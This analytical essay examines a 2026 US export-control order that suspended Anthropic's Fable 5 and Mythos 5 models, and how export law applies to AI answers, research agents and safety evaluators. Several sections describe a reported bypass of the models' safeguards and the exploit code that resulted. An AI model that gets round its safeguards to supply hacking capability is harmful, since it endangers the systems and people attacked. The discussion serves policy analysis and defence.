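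The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or providing it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Americans could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone that evening.

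Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the first letter, sent a second on 26 June. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

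### How an is-informed letter works

BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. An is-informed letter instead tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia about sales to China, most recently in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

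The letter is useful when officials learn of a shipment that might reach the wrong buyer and don't have time to write a rule. A company that receives one can apply for a licence and keep selling to everyone else. Neither option helped Anthropic much, because a licence usually takes weeks and the company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

The Department cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

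The second ground fits the order badly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The risk that a Russian agent could open an account as a Canadian would be a good reason to demand identity checks, but a weaker reason to bar real Canadians. The emerging-technology provision isn't tied to a list of countries, so it would have had to justify most of the order.

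The order was also hard to reconcile with the president's own policy. On 2 June he had signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release and expressly did not create mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that ten days later the Department imposed mandatory licensing on one company. This is a fair criticism of the policy but a weak legal argument, because an executive order that creates no new licensing power doesn't remove the powers an agency already has.

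### Two accounts of the bypass

The government has not published its evidence, so its account comes mainly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards, and the result made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access.

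Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that no tester had found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

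In its more detailed account of 30 June, Anthropic conceded that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

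These tests are the best public evidence on the dispute, though they come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. One outside expert who read the Amazon report, Luta Security head Katie Moussouris, agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". Anthropic had given her the report, but she had no obvious reason to play down a real threat.

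Much of the disagreement is about what should count as dangerous. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two tests. Under the first, officials restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't. Under the second, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other tools already offer it. Anthropic's evidence is a strong answer under the first test but almost irrelevant under the second.

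Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second test too easily, because nobody can take an ability back after it has spread, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late. But nearly every advanced model has some sensitive ability, so the test could justify controlling almost all of them. The administration didn't apply it that broadly. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. By that reasoning, the bypass mattered only if it unlocked abilities at that level, and Anthropic's tests suggest that it didn't.

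Officials may have had a better argument that they never made in public. Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards two days after the release. If a friendly company could find a bypass so quickly, a hostile one with more time might find a worse one, and the same safeguards restricted access to the full abilities of Mythos. This would justify concern even if the first bypass was harmless. How much concern was justified depends on how hard the remaining safeguards were to defeat. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered them extraordinarily strong before and after the repair.

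### Other explanations

Some observers doubt that the bypass was the real reason. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, notes claims that officials were angry with Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

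Others see the order as retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Judges disagreed about the Pentagon's earlier action. One ruled for Anthropic in August (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but a divided appeals court panel in Washington later sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling explains why a different department sent the June letter.

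### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

If a nurse in Toronto asks Fable 5 to repair a spreadsheet, the model sends a corrected formula across the border but remains on its server. To treat this as an export of the model, the Department had to argue that using something remotely amounts to receiving it.

The letter covered both sending the models abroad and any "release of the model" to a foreign national, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The essay calls it a considerable stretch to describe a reply to a prompt as a release, since the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS had taken the opposite view from the letter in its three advisory opinions on cloud software, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS more power over remote use.

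BIS's 2016 rule supports this objection, since a release has to reveal the technology itself and potential access isn't enough. A chatbot's answer shows what the model can do in one instance, but not how to build the model.

The Department would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival's model doesn't contain the original's weights, but it may acquire some of the same abilities. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models this way, so it would have had trouble denying that the danger was real.

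The Harvard essay responds by drawing an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, slowly and with difficulty. The essay argues that a chat likewise shouldn't count as a release just because it could be used for distillation.

The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the exemption for object code applies only inside the United States. Sending controlled object code abroad is still an export. The exemption therefore helps the foreign engineer in San Francisco more than the nurse in Toronto, whose better argument is that nobody sent her the model. Distillation is also a poor justification for such a broad order. It takes a great many questions, and the nurse's single spreadsheet would be no use to a rival laboratory. The obvious remedy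 would be to limit or investigate customers who ask unusually large numbers of questions.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model. If a foreign hacker got instructions from Fable for building a controlled cyber tool, those instructions might be information necessary for a controlled item, and the hacker would plainly have received them. This theory avoids the problem of release and fits the traditional aim of export law better than a ban on the model does. But the letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer. To justify blocking every answer, the Department would have had to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate out the dangerous ones, so the legal dispute would again depend on the factual one.

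It is also unclear whether the models were controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that the letter didn't identify any item whose development, production or use required the models. The word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology dates from at least 1996 and did not refer to AI. The weights would fit the definition better but, as Rozenshtein observes, ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees.

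Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was published, since the EAR exclude software that is widely available to the public. The Harvard essay calls this argument plausible, but it looks weaker than the one about release, because anyone could sign up to use Fable but nobody outside the company could obtain a copy or pass one on.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, challenged the order instead. Its software team includes Canadians who work in Canada, so the order would have affected the company even if Anthropic had been able to maintain access for Americans.

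Legion sued the government in a Washington federal court on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never recover ground lost to competitors during a suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statute. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects.

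The Department lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case, according to Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Like several of the encryption cases, the dispute ended with the restriction gone and the government's power untested. HSF Kramer suggests that Anthropic's experience is a reason to cooperate rather than litigate. The evidence for this is weak, because the lawsuit was only seven days old when the negotiations succeeded, and the threat of a hearing may have contributed to their success.

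### Who lost access

The order and the shutdown affected different groups:

| Group | Fable 5, 12–30 June | Mythos 5, 12–26 June | Mythos 5, 26–30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| American users | Lawful, but Anthropic had shut it off | Lawful, but Anthropic had shut it off | Approved organisations regained access |
| Foreign users | Licence required | Licence required | Licence required, except for foreign employees of approved partners |
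| Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence required | Licence required | Exempt |

The order itself cut off foreign users, but Americans lost access because Anthropic also had no nationality checks. A company that already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, though they would have had less privacy. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. HSF Kramer presumes that the order was the reason.

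Even good checks would have had limits, since, as the R Street Institute notes, nothing in the order stopped an American from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. But the institute goes too far in concluding that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because Anthropic's customers depended on its service and the company could end that service within hours. The hard part was telling which customers were foreign.

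Some of the people who lost access were working on safety. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models when they went offline. Anthropic's foreign engineers couldn't lawfully use them either, and Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The second letter let those engineers use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for the last four days of the controls, but they still needed a licence for Fable 5.

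In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) emphasise that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without notice and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that countries without their own leading AI developers should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. These are sensible precautions for a hospital or a power company, whatever the merits of the June order, because a commercial provider can also withdraw a product.

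### Rivals and lost trust

The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as something any business could download and run regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe all three announcements as responses to the order.

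The order probably influenced the advertising, and Sakana's slogan refers directly to export controls. But the order can't have caused Z.ai to build a model overnight, and the release date may have been fixed weeks before. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come from something else, such as price, because it took well over a year and the order lasted less than three weeks.

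They say the episode damaged trust in American AI around the world, which is plausible but unmeasured. Anthropic and its competitors could test this with their sales records. If the order frightened foreign customers, they should have switched suppliers faster than American customers did after June, and by a wider margin than in the spring.

The benefits are just as hard to measure. Nobody has published evidence of an attack that the order prevented. Anthropic changed its safeguards before the order was reversed, so the quick reversal doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary. This one case does show that such an order is feasible for a model people use over a network, because the Department got such a model withdrawn worldwide in about five hours.

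### The terms of Fable's return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconveniences users whether or not the original bypass was dangerous. Blocked requests go to an older model instead.

The company also promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued existing cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models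 are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft uses four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about specific criteria. The first criterion reflects Anthropic's view that an ability matters less if other models already offer it, so a government that preferred Hoefer's second test would want a different scale.

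In its first statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It objected that this order came from a private letter with no published standard.

### Other developers and a general rule

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release its next models, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limited release, which OpenAI called a short-term step. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration "extended the restrictions" to GPT-5.6, but there is no sign that OpenAI received an export-control letter. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also describes a government request.

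The executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary reviews, so officials might have asked OpenAI for a staged release anyway. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product for refusing a similar request. One person told Axios that the June letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer risk defying the White House. OpenAI's quick agreement is consistent with that account, but the company may also have thought a gradual release was prudent.

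As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a general rule on access to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* page lists the November rule on remote use of chips but nothing comparable for models. Mayer Brown had suggested that the bureau could put models above a stated technical threshold into a holding category on the control list, so that every developer would know what concerned officials. Until the bureau does something similar, a company with a model as capable as Mythos has to ask officials what concerns them. An administration official told Axios that any such model would need to go through the government before release.

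Other developers may also have received letters, even though there is no public rule. BIS sends is-informed letters in confidence, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic had to tell its customers why the models had stopped working.

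## How the rules apply to AI systems that do research

The June 2026 letter restricted two models without identifying specific answers that foreigners shouldn't see. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group led by a former State Department lawyer, asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of equipment on the US Munitions List, which sets out what the ITAR control. It worked with an expert who had classified items for the State Department. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, every model gave information in at least one category that would probably count as ITAR-controlled technical data.

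The testers asked plain questions and used no tricks to get past the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably get more. The test showed that the models can give controlled answers, but it didn't measure how often they do. "At least one category" could mean a single answer per model. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. The institute has sensibly kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't check the expert's judgement. A controlled answer isn't necessarily dangerous, because the ITAR also cover repair instructions for ordinary military parts.

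The institute also did not compare the models with a search engine. It could have estimated how much the models added by having people answer the same questions using only the web, then having the expert classify both sets of answers without knowing their source.

### Who exports an answer

The legal definitions of "technology" and "technical data" depend on what information is for, so they apply equally to information produced by an engineer or a model. Identifying the exporter is harder when a user in China types a question and a server in Virginia sends the answer. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. Just Security argues that this must be the company that runs the model, at least if it also developed the model and keeps the weights. The user is the recipient, while the company chooses the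 safeguards and decides who gets an account. Civil liability doesn't depend on intent, so a company couldn't automatically escape it by showing that a user had got around the model's safeguards.

The company could reply by citing two earlier BIS positions. One is that a business renting out computing power does not export what its customers make with it. The other is that when a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker causes the release, not the database's owner. The hacker comparison is fairly good when a customer disguises a forbidden request. The comparison with rented computing power is weaker, because those customers supply their own engineering knowledge, whereas here the model supplies it.

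If the company is the exporter, complying is nearly impossible. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of information, and whether an answer needs a licence also depends on the user's nationality and location. In an example from Just Security, the same answer can go freely to a Canadian in Canada, needs a licence for a South African in the United States, and can't go to a Russian in Russia at all. Users can lie about both. The company could refuse every question on a controlled subject, but the two sets of rules cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing that the model would be of little use to ordinary engineers.

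Enforcement is easier in one respect, because the company can log every word of the exchange, whereas a conversation between two engineers over lunch leaves no record. But investigators would need to know which of millions of logs to ask for.

### Whether a fresh answer is published

Models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers repeat published information and are not controlled. Just Security explains why other answers may be controlled. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has written down, or work out something new. The Commerce Department made a similar argument about the Romanian refinery plans, which it treated as unpublished even if each detail was in a book. The ITAR also require information to reach the public through one of several listed routes, and training data from a website may not have. The model also sends its reply to one user,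 while both sets of rules require the information to be available to the public.

The last argument is the most open to dispute. If anyone with an account can ask the same question and get much the same answer, the information is arguably as available as an article in a subscription journal. But the article exists before a reader looks for it, whereas a model generates its answer only when somebody asks and may give the next user a different one.

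A company could remove the doubt under the EAR by posting the answer on a public website. The same paradox arises with a published chip recipe, but an AI company loses little by publishing an answer about another industry.

### A research agent advises on making chips

Suppose an American AI laboratory has a research agent, an AI system that can plan and carry out a long investigation with little supervision. The laboratory keeps the agent's results confidential. An American citizen, a French employee in the United States, the laboratory's London subsidiary and a customer in Singapore each ask the agent how to reduce defects in the wraparound gate of an advanced transistor. The agent works out a gas mixture and temperature that appear in no published source. Assume that the laboratory counts as the exporter.

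The answer falls under entry 3E905 if it is "required" technology, meaning that it is peculiarly responsible for the wraparound structure. *Classification Details* adds that the entry covers process know-how for a chip plant but excludes the chip's physical layout and the software that produces that layout. The agent could therefore help design a circuit without giving anyone technology covered by this entry.

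Giving the answer to an American citizen in the United States is not an export. If the citizen forwards it to a friend abroad, the citizen is probably exporting it.

The French employee's case is a deemed export to France and, like that of the French engineer in Oregon, needs no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the more recent citizenship generally governs when a person holds two, so the laboratory would have to ask a dual citizen which one they acquired second.

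Sending the answer to London is an ordinary export, even under common ownership. The laboratory needs a licence unless Britain qualifies under the exception for countries with equivalent controls, or BIS's general licence for gate-all-around technology covers an older collaboration. If the London office then shows the answer to an employee from a third country, the deemed-reexport rule also applies.

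The laboratory needs a licence to serve the Singapore customer, because 3E905 covers exports to every country. Advice outside that entry may need one too. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, and according to Morrison Foerster, that requirement also covers related technology. The laboratory could therefore need a licence for the agent to answer a Singaporean company's questions about AI chip design, even if the company never asks about wraparound gates.

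### The same agent finds a better training algorithm

The four users now ask how to train a language model with a third of the usual computation, and the agent finds a method. The method is unpublished, and it is plausibly technology because it is information for developing software. The laboratory has to look for a matching entry on the control list.

No export-control entry seems to cover a method of training AI. Base's *Computers*, a June 2026 copy of the relevant category, has 23 entries on subjects such as advanced computers, quantum computers and software for controlling intrusion tools, but none describes such a method. The two nearest entries are old. One covers software that automatically generates source code, which sounds like an AI coding agent but doesn't include a way of training one. The other covers technology for equipment that processes several streams of data at once. Both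 are lightly controlled, for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*, the chart that matches reasons for control with countries, requires no licence on those grounds for France, Britain or Singapore.

The entry for model weights didn't cover training algorithms even before BIS removed it in November. It covered the weights of certain closed models, not the procedure for producing them. The chip entries don't cover a training algorithm either, because nobody needs it to design or manufacture advanced chips, even though it runs on them.

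SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* reaches the same conclusion about machine-learning algorithms in general. These algorithms have so many uses that they usually fail the "required" test, even when an exporter uses them to build a controlled model. Training data are more likely to meet the test, because someone may collect and label images specifically for one weapon. Export law can therefore cover specialised AI development more easily than the general methods it uses.

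Unlisted technology is still subject to some controls. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls* explains that BIS can tell a company it needs a licence for an otherwise uncontrolled AI model if officials see a risk that the recipient will use it to develop a missile. The laboratory also couldn't freely send the algorithm to a company on a restricted-party list or to an embargoed country, though none of these restrictions applies to an ordinary customer in Singapore.

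| User | New chip-making step (3E905) | New training algorithm (no entry found) |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen in the United States | No export | No export |
| French employee in the United States | Deemed export, but no licence | Deemed export, but no licence |
| London subsidiary | Licence, unless an exception or general licence applies | No licence |
| Customer in Singapore | Licence | No licence, unless the customer or intended use is barred |

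The difference is largest for the customer in Singapore. The laboratory would need a licence to sell this customer more advanced chips, but not to share an algorithm that lets its existing chips do the training work of three times as many. The customer could use the algorithm to build a better research agent, which might help with chips, chemistry and codebreaking. The rules therefore cover knowledge about listed hazards but not the capability that speeds up work on all of them.

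AI companies have commercial reasons to keep good training methods secret, much as chip makers guard their processes. This secrecy limits the practical harm for now. But if a company sells access to a capable research agent, its customers may be able to rediscover the method by asking the agent for it.

BIS could try to write an entry for training algorithms. Cremean explains that the Export Control Reform Act requires officials to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Controlling an algorithm that foreign researchers are also pursuing, and that an engineer could explain in an email, would be hard to justify on at least two of these grounds. The entry would also be hard to word. If it covered any method that halves the cost of training, it would need a baseline,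 which would shift with every published improvement.

### Four papers on lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record (*AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, December 2026). The attack would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems far faster than expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break the current American standards, but expects it to improve (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, November 2026).

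The American control list covers systems for defeating encryption and the technology for developing them, so an unpublished attack could conceivably need a licence. But if Anthropic intended to publish this one and had accepted no secrecy restriction, the work probably counted as fundamental research even before 30 November, and Anthropic could have shown a draft to a cryptographer of any nationality under the EAR. The wording of the fundamental research exclusion does not require a person to have made the discovery.

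If the attack had instead broken the standards and Anthropic had decided to keep it secret, the exclusion would no longer have covered later disclosures. If the attack matched an entry, warning a foreign team that maintains widely used encryption software might then have required a licence, just when foreign experts most needed the information.

Because the papers are now public, the EAR allows anyone to explain them to anyone. That permission doesn't automatically cover an AI agent's adaptation of the attack to a particular product, because the adaptation is new and the customer may want it kept private. Each improvement the panel expects will also start out unpublished.

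Because the proofs are machine-checked, a reader can find out whether the argument is correct without an expert's help, which makes the written account unusually useful. Collins's laser builders had no such check, and could follow a diagram exactly and still not know why their device failed.

The four results came from a model that Anthropic was still using internally at the time. Export law can classify each result separately, but it has no entry for the model's ability to produce more.

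### Evaluators who may not see the answers

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could help somebody develop a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Specialists try to draw dangerous information out of the model, judge how useful it is, and record which safeguards failed. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that the prompts, answers and reports can be controlled information. The results are confidential, so the exclusion for published information generally doesn't apply. An American tester who shows a controlled answer to a British colleague at the next desk therefore makes a deemed export.

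Many leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or from the European Union. A company that wants their help may need permission from two agencies. Bloomfield and colleagues say this can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations in weeks. BIS averaged 62 days across all applications in 2025, which suggests that a month is optimistic. The company can delay the release, use only American testers, or risk a violation.

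The EAR are more manageable than the ITAR. They require no licence to share certain biological technology with members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover information about these agents. Under both systems, the licensing agency can grant authorisations that last several years for named recipients. A company could therefore get its regular evaluators authorised in advance, and licensing delays would matter most when it needs a new specialist shortly before a release.

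American testers also face some uncertainty. The EAR forbid US persons to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith safety test shouldn't count, which is surely right, but they want BIS to confirm this so that researchers don't have to assume it.

In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to run such tests. OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, but the legal texts do create the problem it described. The size of the problem is much less clear, because Bloomfield and colleagues don't identify a test that a company abandoned or weakened. The June 2026 order is a more direct example, since it interrupted the British government's testing of two Claude models.

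The same rules also give companies a reason to test models before release, because a developer may be responsible if its model passes controlled biological information to foreigners. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exception for approved organisations that work with evaluators from low-risk countries, screen them and keep records for audits. The exception seems worthwhile because, although an evaluator could still leak a dangerous answer, a poorly tested model could give the same answer to many more people.

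### Guidance under present law

Just Security wants BIS and the State Department to explain how the existing rules apply to AI answers. The agencies would concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, accept that safeguards sometimes fail, and consider whether foreign models can already give the same information. SIPRI similarly wants governments to say which uses of AI should trigger controls and how they interpret the term "required".

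Guidance is the quickest available remedy because it needs no vote in Congress. It could settle who the exporter is, let foreign evaluators do their work, and clarify for developers how far the June letter's reasoning extends. Mayer Brown warns that, read broadly, that reasoning could cover cloud services whose answers foreigners see, as well as foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure.

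But guidance can only explain the rules, and the rules are tied to particular items. Even if BIS explained clearly how the rules treat chip-making advice, the Singapore customer could still receive the training algorithm. Hoefer adds that these powers were designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item and fit badly with a service that anyone can call at any time. Developers may also doubt that guidance would protect them, because the June letter was hard to reconcile with three of BIS's own advisory opinions.

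### A statute for models

Congress could instead require developers to test powerful models before release and let the government block unsafe ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed such a system in a June 2026 essay, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Testing suits research agents better than a control list does, because a test can measure how much an agent speeds up research without matching every answer to an item on the list. The system would also apply to American and foreign users alike, so developers wouldn't have to check users' nationality.

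The most serious objection is constitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine how free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment could expose model licensing to legal challenge. They think the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs. Safeguards like those Vagle proposes could reduce the risk, but Congress would then have to write a definition of the danger that is precise enough for a judge to apply.

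A fixed threshold would soon become imprecise. Historical estimates suggest that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, within three years a model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations would match one trained with 10²⁶ operations today. Congress could let an agency update the number, but this would give the agency back some of the discretion that a statute was meant to limit.

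The law would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally. Claude's lattice results came from such a model, so a requirement that began at release would not have covered them.

### Open abroad, regulated at home

Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models available worldwide and regulate them at home. They argue that three years of chip controls failed to create a lasting lead over China, and that cutting off foreign customers leads them to use Chinese models instead. They also reject the idea that domestic regulation would mean losing a race with China. China requires developers to pass a security assessment and register public AI services, and more than 700 large models had gone through this process by the end of 2025.

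The Chinese example shows that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. It is weaker evidence that review catches dangerous research abilities, since China also uses it to control political content. The claim about chips has a similar problem. The gap between American and Chinese models may have narrowed despite the controls, but nobody can observe how fast China would have advanced with all the chips it wanted.

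Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed, which is the best argument against their position. Domestic law offers little remedy when that actor is a foreign government. A domestic review can make the released model safer, but a weapons laboratory could still use it for ordinary engineering work that no safeguard is designed to block. Openness does the least harm when rivals already have comparable models, so the case for it weakens whenever an American company gets well ahead.

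### Limits on AI research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, would go furthest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe.

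Scher and colleagues recognise that limits on computation wouldn't be enough if algorithms kept improving. They cite Ho and colleagues (2024) for the yearly fall in the computation needed for training, and for the estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. Article VIII of the draft would therefore restrict research on training methods that greatly increase general capability or reduce the computation needed, on methods for training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

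Of the four approaches, only this one would clearly stop the agent from giving the training algorithm to the customer in Singapore. It would also stop the American citizen from receiving it.

The deemed-export rule is a poor model for containing restricted research, although the draft cites it as one existing framework that could help. The rule restricts what foreigners may learn but leaves Americans free to do the research, discuss it with each other and usually publish it. A ban on everyone's research is much closer to the Atomic Energy Act, which the draft also cites and which the government used against The Progressive. No higher court has decided whether that law's controls on privately created information are constitutional. Mark and Scher treat the classification of AI research as legally vulnerable too.

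Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They support them anyway because they think continued AI progress could lead to human extinction, so their case depends heavily on how likely that is. Losing years of useful AI research might be worthwhile to someone who puts the danger at one in ten, as they say many experts do, but probably not to someone who thinks it is remote.

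Verification is the main practical difficulty. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which makes this feasible, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. The plan also assumes that people do the research. Inspectors could interview all 5,000 and still miss a training method that an AI agent found, unless they could also examine the agents' work. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research substantially. They acknowledge that once models can automate much of that research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring.
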